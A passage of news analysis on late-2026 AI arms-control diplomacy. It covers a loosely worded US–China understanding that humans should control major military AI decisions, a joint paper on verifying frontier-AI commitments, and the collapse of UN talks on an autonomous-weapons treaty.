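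Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip rules. Xi called for cooperation to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed on something more specific, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

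This is the closest the two countries have come to a limit on AI autonomy, and it is very loose. Bessent also said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which covers far more than major actions. Neither phrase makes clear whether an officer who accepts a machine's target list in four seconds counts as involved. No written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

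Either president could also lose the ability to keep his promises. Analysts told CNA that Trump had less room to do so after the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that brings Chinese and Western AI specialists together, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by authors from both sides. In it, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the United States and China could turn broad aims into "concrete, checkable claims". They discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which they treat as complementary. They caution that some of the mechanisms are much less mature than others and that the authorities and companies involved would have to help test them. This approach would clearly suit the statement about military AI, since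 inspectors cannot check it until somebody defines "major" and "involved".

### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed human control of weapons for much longer, under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. At the convention's review conference in Geneva, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Around 100 states supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

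The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays the Guardian's account, which attributes the collapse to Russian objections. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, adds that the United States and Israel also opposed the proposed approach. A day earlier, Bessent had presented human control over major military actions as an achievement of Trump's trip to Asia. The American government is evidently more willing to accept an unwritten understanding with one rival than a binding rule for everyone.

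The members agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028, though it may not be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but accepted that others could see it as a disappointment. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The same consensus rule will apply to the next two years of talks, so a state that objected in 2026 can object again.

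The supporters could negotiate elsewhere. In the 1990s, after talks under the same convention produced only partial restrictions on landmines, a group of states wrote its own complete ban and opened it for signature in 1997. More than 160 countries have joined, but the United States, Russia and China have not.
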